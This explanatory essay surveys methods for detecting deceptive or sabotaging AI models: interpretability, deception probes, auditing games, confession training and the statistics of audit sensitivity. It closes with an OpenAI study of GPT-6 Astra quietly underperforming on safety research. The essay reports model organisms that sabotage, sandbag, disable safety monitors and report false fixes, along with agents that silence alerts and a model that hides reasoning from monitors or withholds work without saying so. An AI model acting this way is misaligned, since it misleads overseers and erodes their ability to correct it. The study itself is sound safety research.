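Many researchers have hoped that interpretability would provide highly reliable safeguards. They reason that a deceptive AI could say whatever its developers want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once accepted this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He agrees that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence, but thinks the argument's supporters hold interpretability to a lower standard.

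He gives three main reasons for doubt. The tools make errors, researchers have no ground truth to compare their output with, and a failure to find deception can't prove that none exists. The lack of ground truth was a problem in Anthropic's work on the deleted test file. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for one. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because the references were so frequent, and suspected that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small. Anthropic may well be right, but it had to choose between the two tools without a known answer to check them against.

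Researchers would have to understand nearly all of the model to rule out deception. One commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of it, they could run only that part. Another replied that published explanations typically account for only 20–50% of the small parts they cover. Even when a natural language autoencoder explains 80% of the variance in a layer, nobody can tell whether the remaining 20% contains a motive.

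Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he is mainly discussing AI far more capable than any person. He is more hopeful about the still powerful but less extreme systems that will come first. A developer deciding whether to add a monitor this year could accept his argument and still find interpretability useful.

### The shortage of confirmed deception

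A more immediate difficulty is that nobody knows how often these methods work on the cases that matter most. Measuring a detector's sensitivity requires examples of models that are definitely deceiving and others that definitely aren't. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have such examples for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something.

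Some apparent deception is only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door may have learned that whining gets it let into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would act differently against a different opponent. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog, so a detector that catches it may fail on a model that plans its lies.

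Some of the lying that researchers see in models may be acting. Researchers often get models to lie by placing them in a story. One scenario in MASK, a widely used honesty test, casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. It may have been writing a character who lies, which an author can do without trying to deceive the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write such prompts, its most common guesses included AI safety researchers.

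A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They didn't have this difficulty when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case Gemini was wrong but not lying.

All three problems arise because researchers have to infer a model's beliefs and its goals at the same time. Someone who sees a dog staring at unattended food can guess what the dog believes because they already know it wants to eat. Researchers aren't sure of either the beliefs or the goals of a language model. Training a model organism doesn't fully solve this, since researchers still have to check whether the model adopted the belief or goal they tried to give it.

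### Probes that look for lies instead of motives

One way round the shortage is to detect something easier to label. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes to recognise statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, balanced between honest and dishonest. Nearly all of the lies contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, so the researchers could label them without investigating each model's beliefs.

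To test the probes on sabotage, they gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user hadn't requested. After each action they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, meaning it ranked a random sabotage step above a random innocent one 98.7% of the time. The best monitor that read only the agents' actions reached 97.7% and was far more expensive to run. The probe's advantage was larger when the cut-off was strict enough to flag only 1% of innocent steps. At that cut-off, on one large model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor running on Kimi K3, another large model.

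These agents were following instructions to sabotage, so the result doesn't show that a probe would catch a model acting on a motive of its own. Hollinsworth and colleagues came closer to that case in a second experiment, which used eight model organisms, each trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. They tested whether probes could distinguish these false denials from true denials of goals the models didn't have. The probes' AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, around 80% for two more, and 63% for the last. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective on most of the same models.

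One model organism shows how a probe can miss a goal that depends on circumstances. The researchers trained the model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials when the instructions said the user was a business customer, but 2% when they said the user was on the free tier. The model may not have represented the goal at all in the free-tier setting, in which case the probe was working properly. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have passed the model.

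A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when its false-alarm rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With the cut-off set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long task. If 1% of innocent turns are flagged and the errors are independent, an honest run of 50 turns has about a 39% chance of being flagged at least once.

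Probes' performance also depends on how researchers build them. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes approach perfect scores on standard tests but fail when the texts change, largely because their training examples were too narrow. Wider training data should therefore help, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes were still improving when the data ran out. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and finds that the wording of the system prompt, the instructions given to the model in advance, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception with hindsight improved results more than three times as much as choosing one probe for all of them. A developer worried about a specific kind of deception, such as falsified test results, can therefore probably do better with a probe built to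 detect it.

### What an imperfect signal adds

Despite his pessimism, Nanda argues that interpretability can supply a "de-correlated signal", meaning evidence whose errors differ from those of other methods. He has since become more enthusiastic about the simplest tools, and told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that probes, a boring technique, "actually work". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how his team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to methods it could test on concrete safety tasks.

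A second signal adds more when its errors overlap less with those of the first, as with the two 70% tests in the invented example. Few researchers have measured this overlap for interpretability. In the hidden-goal experiment, a simple comparison of how likely the model was to admit or deny lying did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%. The probe would still be valuable if it caught organisms that the comparison missed, but the medians don't show whether it did.

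Disagreement between two methods doesn't prove that both are useful. Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness, and its scores were only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's. The two may have been detecting different aspects of evaluation awareness, or one may have been mostly noise. Anthropic had more confidence in the cases that both flagged, which is sensible when both methods are weak.

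### The decline of written reasoning as evidence

A model's chain of thought is the other place to look for its motives, and anyone can read it without special tools. Smith and colleagues consider a clearly written intention to deceive to be the least ambiguous evidence of deception available. The chain of thought is especially useful on hard tasks, where a model probably has to write down some intermediate steps to succeed. But a model that could choose what to write might leave out the incriminating parts.

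OpenAI measured this ability in GPT-6 Astra with more than 13,000 tasks that required the model to alter its written reasoning. Financial Express reports that Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. The tasks test what a model can do when asked, so a model could score highly without having any motive to mislead anyone.

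Other results are more worrying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, and it sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary text, so the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI still judges Astra to be better aligned than Sol, and most of the evasion happened only because the test required it.

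The two findings are hard to interpret together, though. If the monitor in OpenAI's replay of coding tasks relied partly on written reasoning, Astra may have received fewer serious flags than Sol partly because it wrote less that looked suspicious. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought.

Probes are an obvious candidate because they can work with the written reasoning removed, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes were generally more accurate on larger models than on the smallest ones. But researchers often use the chain of thought to decide which examples are lies. In the hidden-goal experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the false denials that a monitor reading the chain of thought had also flagged. If evidence of lying stops appearing in the chain of thought, researchers will find it harder to confirm that their probes work.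 Probes tested only on lies that are evident from the reasoning may also miss other lies.

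## Measuring how often audits find a planted motive

A long run of clean audits reveals little about how sensitive the audits are, because nobody knows how many of the audited models were misaligned. A developer can estimate sensitivity only by auditing models with known flaws. Similarly, a customs office can count the smugglers it catches, but to estimate what share it misses, it has to send some of its own staff through with hidden parcels.

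In an auditing game, a model organism works like one of those parcels. If the researchers also include some benign models, they can measure the false-positive rate as well.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with the model that adds chocolate to recipes because it believes reward models give recipes with chocolate higher scores. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not find it.

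Access may well explain why this team failed, but one failure is weak evidence for that. If exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. All four teams also studied the same model, so three successes out of four are some evidence of how teams vary but a poor estimate of sensitivity, or how often an audit would find a planted motive in a different model. The game included no benign models, so it gives no false-positive rate.

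Later work somewhat supports the idea that access matters. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. At first, an automated interrogator could get the model to admit that it exploited errors in reward models. After the researchers trained the model to conceal this, it almost never confessed, even when the interrogator already knew. Marks and colleagues had also tried two unusual ways of prompting the original model, which revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but neither worked on the rebuilt model after the concealment training.

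A sparse autoencoder still revealed a clue inside the model, a feature that became active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged users to vote, all of which it believed reward models liked. But the feature also responds to chemistry terms and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they point out that they ran no auditing game, so they can't say whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know what to look for.

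### Sabotage that the model doesn't hide

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, monitor other agents and assess new models, so a model with a motive to undermine the company would have many chances to do so. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release audit would detect such a model.

The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew a lot about Anthropic's internal work. They instructed it to sabotage that work, collected its responses to real internal tasks, and trained three new models on those responses with the instruction removed. One model trained on responses meant to do as much damage as possible. The other two trained on responses meant to be subtle, and one of these also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing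 the company behave unethically. The researchers didn't train any of the three to evade an audit. They added two benign models for comparison.

An automated auditing agent then generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, estimating a chance above 97% that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic and a chance below 50% for each benign model.

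Some of the evidence was blatant. When asked to repair a monitoring service that kept crashing, one saboteur disabled the service's checks for misaligned behaviour and reported that it had fixed the service. Another refused an employee's unauthorised request, which would have looked like good behaviour to anyone scoring only the action. But in its private reasoning, the model mentioned its hidden goal of sabotage and considered that, if this was a test, refusing might earn it more autonomy to pursue that goal later.

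The automated agent did much worse without Bowman. Only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage stood out in its summary report and average scores. The agent had found the evidence against the other two, and its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but it lost this information when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report. If 20 transcripts out of 2,100 contain clear sabotage, they can move an average by only about 1% of the scale, whereas a person who reads one of them has reason to stop the release. Bowman found most of his evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

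The benign models made the task harder because they misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic sells, probably as a side effect of their extra training. One gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5 instead. But the saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

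### Poor work that looks like honest error

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to spot because each failure can look like a lack of ability. This is a serious problem for developers who test what a model can do to decide how many safeguards it needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at UK AISI in which a red team built five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging.

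Two of the five models were sandbaggers, meaning they deliberately performed below their ability. Cedar imitated a smaller, weaker model on many kinds of test, while Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises. Each had a trigger, known only to the red team, that restored its full ability. Under the rules, a model counted as a sandbagger only if the trigger raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test, which showed that the model had ability it wasn't using.

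The red team also tried to make the three benign models look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched between languages while reasoning, and Yew was a copy of a small model that the red team had padded to look like a larger one.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. It got one model out of five right. It was more than 90% confident that each of the benign models was sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, and relying on them would have improved the team's predictions somewhat. But they also gave false alarms on the red team's planted quirks, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

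In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer greatly improved its scores, which showed the team that Cedar was sandbagging. The team also rightly became less suspicious of Maple, but mistakenly became less suspicious of Oak too. It ended up classifying two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each. The team ran out of time to try the same training on the capture-the-flag exercises, and later analysis suggests that doing so would have exposed Oak.

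The training was an unreliable way to identify sandbaggers because some benign models improved too, but it was very good at stopping sandbagging. One correct demonstration from the relevant test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. A developer who only needs to know what a model can do could therefore train every model this way before testing it, without working out which ones were holding back or why. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, but warn that models with an artificial trigger may reveal their abilities more easily than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

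The contrast with Anthropic's exercise doesn't prove that sandbagging is always harder to find than sabotage, because UK AISI's red team was trying to win and chose both the tests and the misleading quirks. Still, Treutlein and colleagues expect their audit to struggle with models whose work is only slightly bad. No single transcript would prove anything, so an auditor would have to compare average performance across many tasks, and the researchers haven't seen their automated agents make such comparisons well.

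### Why a good tool may not help an investigator

Human auditing games are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, to make 56 models. The behaviours include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Each model learned its behaviour either from example conversations or from documents describing it, and was then trained against confessing in one of two ways.

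The investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then made 10 guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. It did this 16 times for each model and each set of tools. The table shows its success rate with some of the tools, averaged over all 56 models:

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
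| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target continue varied plain texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes the start of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from a separate auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked from outside the model and used a helper to write the prompts. When the investigator wrote the prompts for the same three techniques itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Some tools that worsened the investigator's performance had supplied relevant evidence when the researchers tested them separately. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

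The investigator often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the investigator never tried it. Noisy tools could also distract the investigator. When it read the other auditing agent's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of these runs it used its questions to follow up suspicions from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. Steering towards honesty led some models to admit to misalignment they didn't have, so the investigator pursued false leads.

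The third explanation is that an investigator can have relevant evidence and still misinterpret it. On a model that fakes solutions to programming problems, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding, but it needed to give the model an impossible problem and inspect the code. Sometimes the autoencoder's clues were enough. On one of the models, the investigator identified a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat alone, and in eight of 16 when it also had the autoencoder.

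A probe's or autoencoder's accuracy in isolation may therefore be a poor guide to how much it will improve an audit, though a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools. Success rates also depend greatly on the behaviour. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. With the other agent's transcripts, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. A developer could miss less by combining the two approaches than by using either alone, even though the transcripts lowered the overall average.

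These rates make the investigator look more useful than it would be in one respect, because a developer who received 10 suspicions about every model would have a lot to check. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the investigator would wrongly suspect a benign model. Most of the planted flaws are also closer to habits than to motives. An investigator could correctly report that a model always flatters its users without learning whether it wants approval, a high score or something else.

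### Teaching a model to confess

A developer could also train the model to report its own objectives. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and made two training examples from each, one where the model answers correctly and then confirms that its answer was true, and one where it gives a false answer and admits this when asked. None of the examples mentions a hidden objective.

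They then gave the model four longer tasks, each with a second objective it was told to keep secret. In one, the model had to plan a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address. When asked about its objectives afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret one, but the retrained model nearly always admitted it.

Li and colleagues measure this with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are true) with sensitivity:

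F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The score rose from 0 to 0.98. The retrained model falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases, which implies a sensitivity of roughly 96%. When questioned further, it revealed 28% to 100% of the secret objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. Giving the model an innocent-sounding cover story made no difference on three of the four tasks.

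The training worked only under certain conditions. When the researchers trained the model to admit false answers but not to produce them itself, it revealed no details of its secret objectives. In a separate experiment with very hard questions, the most important factor was whether the admission matched the model's own belief. If the model had to say an answer was false when it believed the answer was true, most of the benefit disappeared, even when the answer was in fact false.

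These results are far better than those of the auditing games, but the hidden objectives came from instructions in the prompt, not from training. The model could read its objective in the conversation and had merely been told to keep quiet about it. A model that acquired a motive during training might be unable to describe it, and might have its own reason to deny it. Li and colleagues didn't test the method on a model trained to conceal its objective, like the one that exploits reward models' errors. The retraining also reduced how often the model followed the developer's instructions when a user contradicted them, from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but doubt that it was the main cause.

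The method also reveals intentions without changing them. The retrained model pursued its secret objectives about as successfully as before and avoided a monitor about as often, so the developer would still need safeguards until it had questioned the model and acted on the answers.

### What three out of three can show

Anthropic's auditor had a perfect score, but on only five models. It caught all three saboteurs among them. If the audit's true sensitivity is s and its results on different models are independent, the chance of catching all three is s³. This chance is 5% when s is 37%, and lower for any smaller s, so 37% is the 95% lower confidence bound on the sensitivity.

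The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If the false-positive rate is f, the chance of clearing both benign models is (1 − f)², which is 5% when f is about 78%. For perfect scores in general:

Lower bound on sensitivity after catching n out of n = 0.05^(1/n)

Upper bound on false-positive rate after no false alarms in m benign models = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

Applying the binomial distribution to imperfect scores gives similar bounds for the UK AISI game:

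| Audit | Misaligned models caught | Sensitivity | Benign models flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, auditor with agent | 3 of 3 | At least 37% | 0 of 2 | At most 78% |
| UK AISI, first phase | 1 of 2 | At least 3% | 3 of 3 | At least 37% |
| UK AISI, second phase | 1 of 2 | At least 3% | 2 of 3 | At least 14% |

The UK AISI bounds on sensitivity are almost useless, and Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate detection rates. Anthropic's result is more informative, but a poor audit could also have produced it. An audit that caught 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flagged 40% of aligned ones would still get all five right about 8% of the time. In the invented example with a 10% chance of misalignment, that audit would have no value, because the developer would use heavy safeguards whatever it found.

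For a best guess rather than a lower bound, suppose someone began by thinking that every sensitivity from 0 to 100% was equally likely, and every false-positive rate too. They would now estimate the sensitivity at 80% and the false-positive rate at 25%. At those rates, the audit would be worth about 3.8 in the invented example, compared with 34 for perfect information. The developer should then withhold a flagged model, but keep the heavy safeguards on a model that passes.

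In that example, dropping the heavy safeguards after a pass required a sensitivity above about 79%. Establishing this with 95% confidence would require the audit to catch all 13 of 13 planted flaws, or 20 of 21 if it missed one. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 10% would require auditing 29 benign models without a false alarm. Few teams will have enough human auditors for this, which is a good reason to develop automated ones, even if they are less skilled.

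Even these numbers are valid only if each model is a separate piece of evidence. Anthropic's three saboteurs came from the same starting model and learned from similar instructions, so catching the second and third may have been easier once the audit could catch the first. AuditBench has the same limitation on a larger scale. Its 896 runs with each set of tools give precise averages for its 56 models, but those models cover only 14 behaviours, and nearly all of the results come from one base model. More runs on the same models would not show how well the investigator performs on other behaviours.

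### Whether the rates carry over to real models

A developer with a large enough sample could measure very accurately how often an audit finds planted flaws and still be wrong about how often it finds real ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning, which is brief additional training on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this training leaves traces that make the flaw easier to discover.

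The researchers had each model read the first few tokens of ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning, and calculated the average difference in its activations. Although the text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, the difference often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary". Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text that resembled the fine-tuning data.

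Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms. An AI investigator given the results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as investigators that could only question the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. When the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, the traces of fine-tuning mostly disappeared, though some models then learned the intended flaw less well. A motive that developed during long and varied training may leave no such traces, so a tool that relies on them could be much less sensitive to real misalignment.

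Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. UK AISI's red team knew roughly which methods the blue team would use and could train its models to defeat some of them, whereas an ordinary developer doesn't deliberately train its model to fool auditors. UK AISI's sandbaggers also never needed to reason in writing about underperforming, because training had built in the behaviour. A real sandbagger might have to work out when and how to underperform, which would give an auditor written reasoning to examine. But Taylor and colleagues note that a real sandbagger might also adapt to the investigation, which their models could not do.

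AuditBench shows how much it matters how a motive is planted. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. In the invented example, a test with a 10% false-positive rate would be worth about 4.6 if its sensitivity were 51.3%, and nothing if it were 22.2%.

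On the easier models, tools that read or altered the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, those tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat. A developer that had practised only on the easier models might therefore also spend its money on the wrong tools. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of planted flaw best represents future misalignment, and recommend testing tools on many kinds.

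Real motives may not resemble the planted ones. If current models have a jumble of motives that happened to do well in training, there may be no single objective for an investigator to name. Such a model might look more like the benign models in Anthropic's exercise, which misbehaved erratically, than like the saboteurs. A model that picked up bad motives from training on faulty environments would be a more realistic test than one with a planted flaw, but researchers would have to establish its motives before they could grade an investigator's answer.

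Real models have also been selected by audits if their developer retrains those that fail and releases those that pass. If retraining removes only the flaws the audit can detect, the audit will be less sensitive to the remaining flaws than it was to the original set, even if the developer measured that original sensitivity correctly. Testing the audit on new model organisms would reveal this decline only if their flaws resembled those that survived retraining.

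Whether an audit's sensitivity to planted flaws carries over to real ones matters less when the audit finds something. Bowman could point to transcripts in which a model disabled a safety monitor, and a colleague could read them without knowing the audit's sensitivity. Anthropic suggests asking whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. A clean audit leaves no such transcript to examine, so its value depends on its sensitivity, which researchers have measured only on planted flaws. A developer thinking of dropping a safeguard because of a clean audit should therefore start from the lowest detection rate that the audit has achieved on any kind of planted flaw.

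## Working out why a model misbehaved

A developer that catches a model misbehaving usually doesn't yet know what to repair. The immediate response is often the same whatever the motive. If an agent hands in poor work, for example, the developer can check the work more closely or give it to another model. The lasting repair depends much more on the cause. A model that learned to score well with a faulty grader needs a better grader, but a model that wants the work to fail might respond to a better grader by hiding its failures better.

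### How to compare explanations

The developer should start by listing possible explanations for what happened, including mundane ones such as a misread instruction or a lack of skill. The next step is to find a situation in which two of these explanations predict different behaviour. The developer then builds two versions of the task that differ only in that respect, runs the model many times on each, and compares the results. If the versions differ in several ways, the developer can't tell which difference mattered.

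A result should change the developer's mind only to the extent that the explanations disagreed about it beforehand. For two explanations, A and B:

Odds of A over B after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if A is true) / (probability of the result if B is true)

If both explanations predict the same result, the fraction is 1 and the test was a waste of effort, however striking the result looks.

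In UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises, stricter instructions greatly reduced GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outsiders. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning but went beyond them anyway, which makes it unlikely that it had simply failed to notice them. A model determined to attack outsiders would have had little reason to stop when the wording changed, so the result favours the explanation that Astra gives weight to a limit only when somebody spells it out. But Astra might also have attacked less because it took the stricter wording as a sign of a test.

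The two OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring are harder to explain. OpenAI wants to know whether they didn't understand why monitoring matters or have a tendency to evade monitoring in particular. According to Help Net Security, the agent that suppressed security alerts had first decided, correctly, that the instruction not to send messages didn't cover automatic alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them, but the first agent then changed its mind. This makes a simple misreading less likely than it first seemed. But OpenAI can't tell from the record whether the agent would also have silenced an alert unrelated to safety, such as one about a full disk. It would have to test that case to find out, and it acknowledged in October that it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

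### Astra's poor work on safety research

OpenAI went further with this method when it investigated a different problem with Astra. In August 2026, some of its researchers noticed that Astra was doing badly on safety and alignment tasks. It added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that one researcher's project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly with another model.

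Such complaints are weak evidence by themselves. Safety tasks may be harder than other tasks, and researchers who suspect a model of sabotage will remember its failures. OpenAI therefore built pairs of coding tasks from codebases with the same technical content. It changed only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. It then graded the work against a checklist that Astra couldn't see.

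Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The technical work was the same, so the safety version can't have been much harder in itself. If the new names and comments had made the code harder to follow, they would probably have lowered Sol's score too. So lack of skill is a poor explanation of the gap, although it may explain why Astra failed most of the items under both framings.

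OpenAI disclosed these results on 4 November and called the behaviour covert underperformance. It had also looked for the behaviour in its employees' everyday use of Codex, its coding product:

| What OpenAI found in Astra's replies or reasoning | Safety and alignment requests | Capabilities requests |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user | 0.25% | 0.11% |
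| An open refusal | 1.63% | 0.56% |
| An expression of ethical doubt | 7.9% | 2.9% |

The 0.25% includes only cases in which Astra wrote down its decision, so the true rate of quiet underperformance could be higher. In one case, a researcher asked for a data export that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. In another, Astra narrowed the scope of an analysis without clearly explaining why.

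### Sabotage or unease

The alarming explanation is that Astra is trying to make safety research fail. A model with a goal that conflicts with its developer's could have a reason to keep the tools for detecting such goals weak, and the blogger thezvi notes that a misaligned model could by doing so ensure that its successor is misaligned too. On this reading, Astra deliberately hides that it is holding back, because a researcher who knew would use another model.

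The milder explanation is that Astra finds some of the tasks dubious. Safety researchers often ask a model to do things that would look bad in another setting, such as attacking a system to find its flaws or training a model to misbehave. Astra learned in training to refuse dangerous requests. A safety task may resemble a dangerous request enough to make Astra reluctant, but not enough to make it refuse.

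Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, leans towards this second reading. In a remark quoted by thezvi, he says there is no evidence of strategy, and he thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra finds the tasks "sketchy" but is reluctant to refuse them openly. Transformer had reported in September that he was worried about deliberately poor work. His two statements are compatible, since a model can deliberately do a task badly because it dislikes it, without any wider plan.

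One of OpenAI's results slightly favours unease over sabotage as the explanation. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by 50%, which would take it from 6 percentage points to about 9. A model that is uneasy about a task should become more uneasy when told to be careful. A saboteur's response is harder to predict. It might take the instruction as a sign of closer scrutiny and sabotage less, or use caution as a cover and sabotage more.

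OpenAI also removed some of the runs and recalculated the gap:

| Runs included | Gap between the two framings |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without explicit decisions to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row is the most informative. A silent saboteur would do poor work in runs where it voiced no doubts, so most of the gap should have been in those runs. Instead, nearly all of it was in runs where Astra expressed at least a brief ethical doubt. A saboteur could still produce this pattern by writing down doubts as an excuse, but it would have to do so in almost every run it sabotaged.

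This comparison doesn't establish that doubt caused the poor work, though, because OpenAI controlled which framing Astra was given but not when Astra expressed doubt. Doubt may be more common on tasks that Astra would have done badly anyway. If so, removing the runs where Astra expressed doubt would shrink the gap even if doubt didn't cause the poor work. A better test would vary the reasons for doubt directly, for example by giving Astra convincing evidence that the work is authorised and contained.

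OpenAI also searched Astra's written reasoning on a large scale. It found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities, influence decisions about its deployment or strategically obstruct safety research. This is weaker evidence than it would have been for an earlier model, because Astra is better at keeping incriminating material out of its reasoning. OpenAI had conceded in its system card that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI now considers excessive caution the most likely explanation, but says it can't rule out motives that Astra didn't write down.

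### Tests that would separate the two

The framing experiment can't separate sabotage from unease because its safety version gave Astra a reason for both. A developer could separate them by choosing tasks that provide a reason for only one:

| Change to the task | If Astra is uneasy | If Astra wants safety research to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Useful safety research with nothing dangerous in it | The gap mostly disappears | The gap remains |
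| Capabilities research that looks ethically dubious | Effort falls here too | Effort stays high |
| A clear statement that declining is acceptable | Open refusals replace most of the quiet underperformance | Quiet underperformance continues |
| Evidence that the work is authorised and contained | Effort rises | Effort changes little |

Suppose a developer initially thinks unease and sabotage are equally likely explanations. If the instruction to be careful would widen the gap 80% of the time under unease and 40% under sabotage, seeing it widen raises the odds in favour of unease to 2 to 1. Suppose also that on harmless safety research the gap would disappear 90% of the time under unease and 20% under sabotage. Seeing it disappear would then multiply the odds by 4.5, to 9 to 1. These percentages are invented, but they show why the developer should focus on tasks where the two explanations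 lead to very different predictions.

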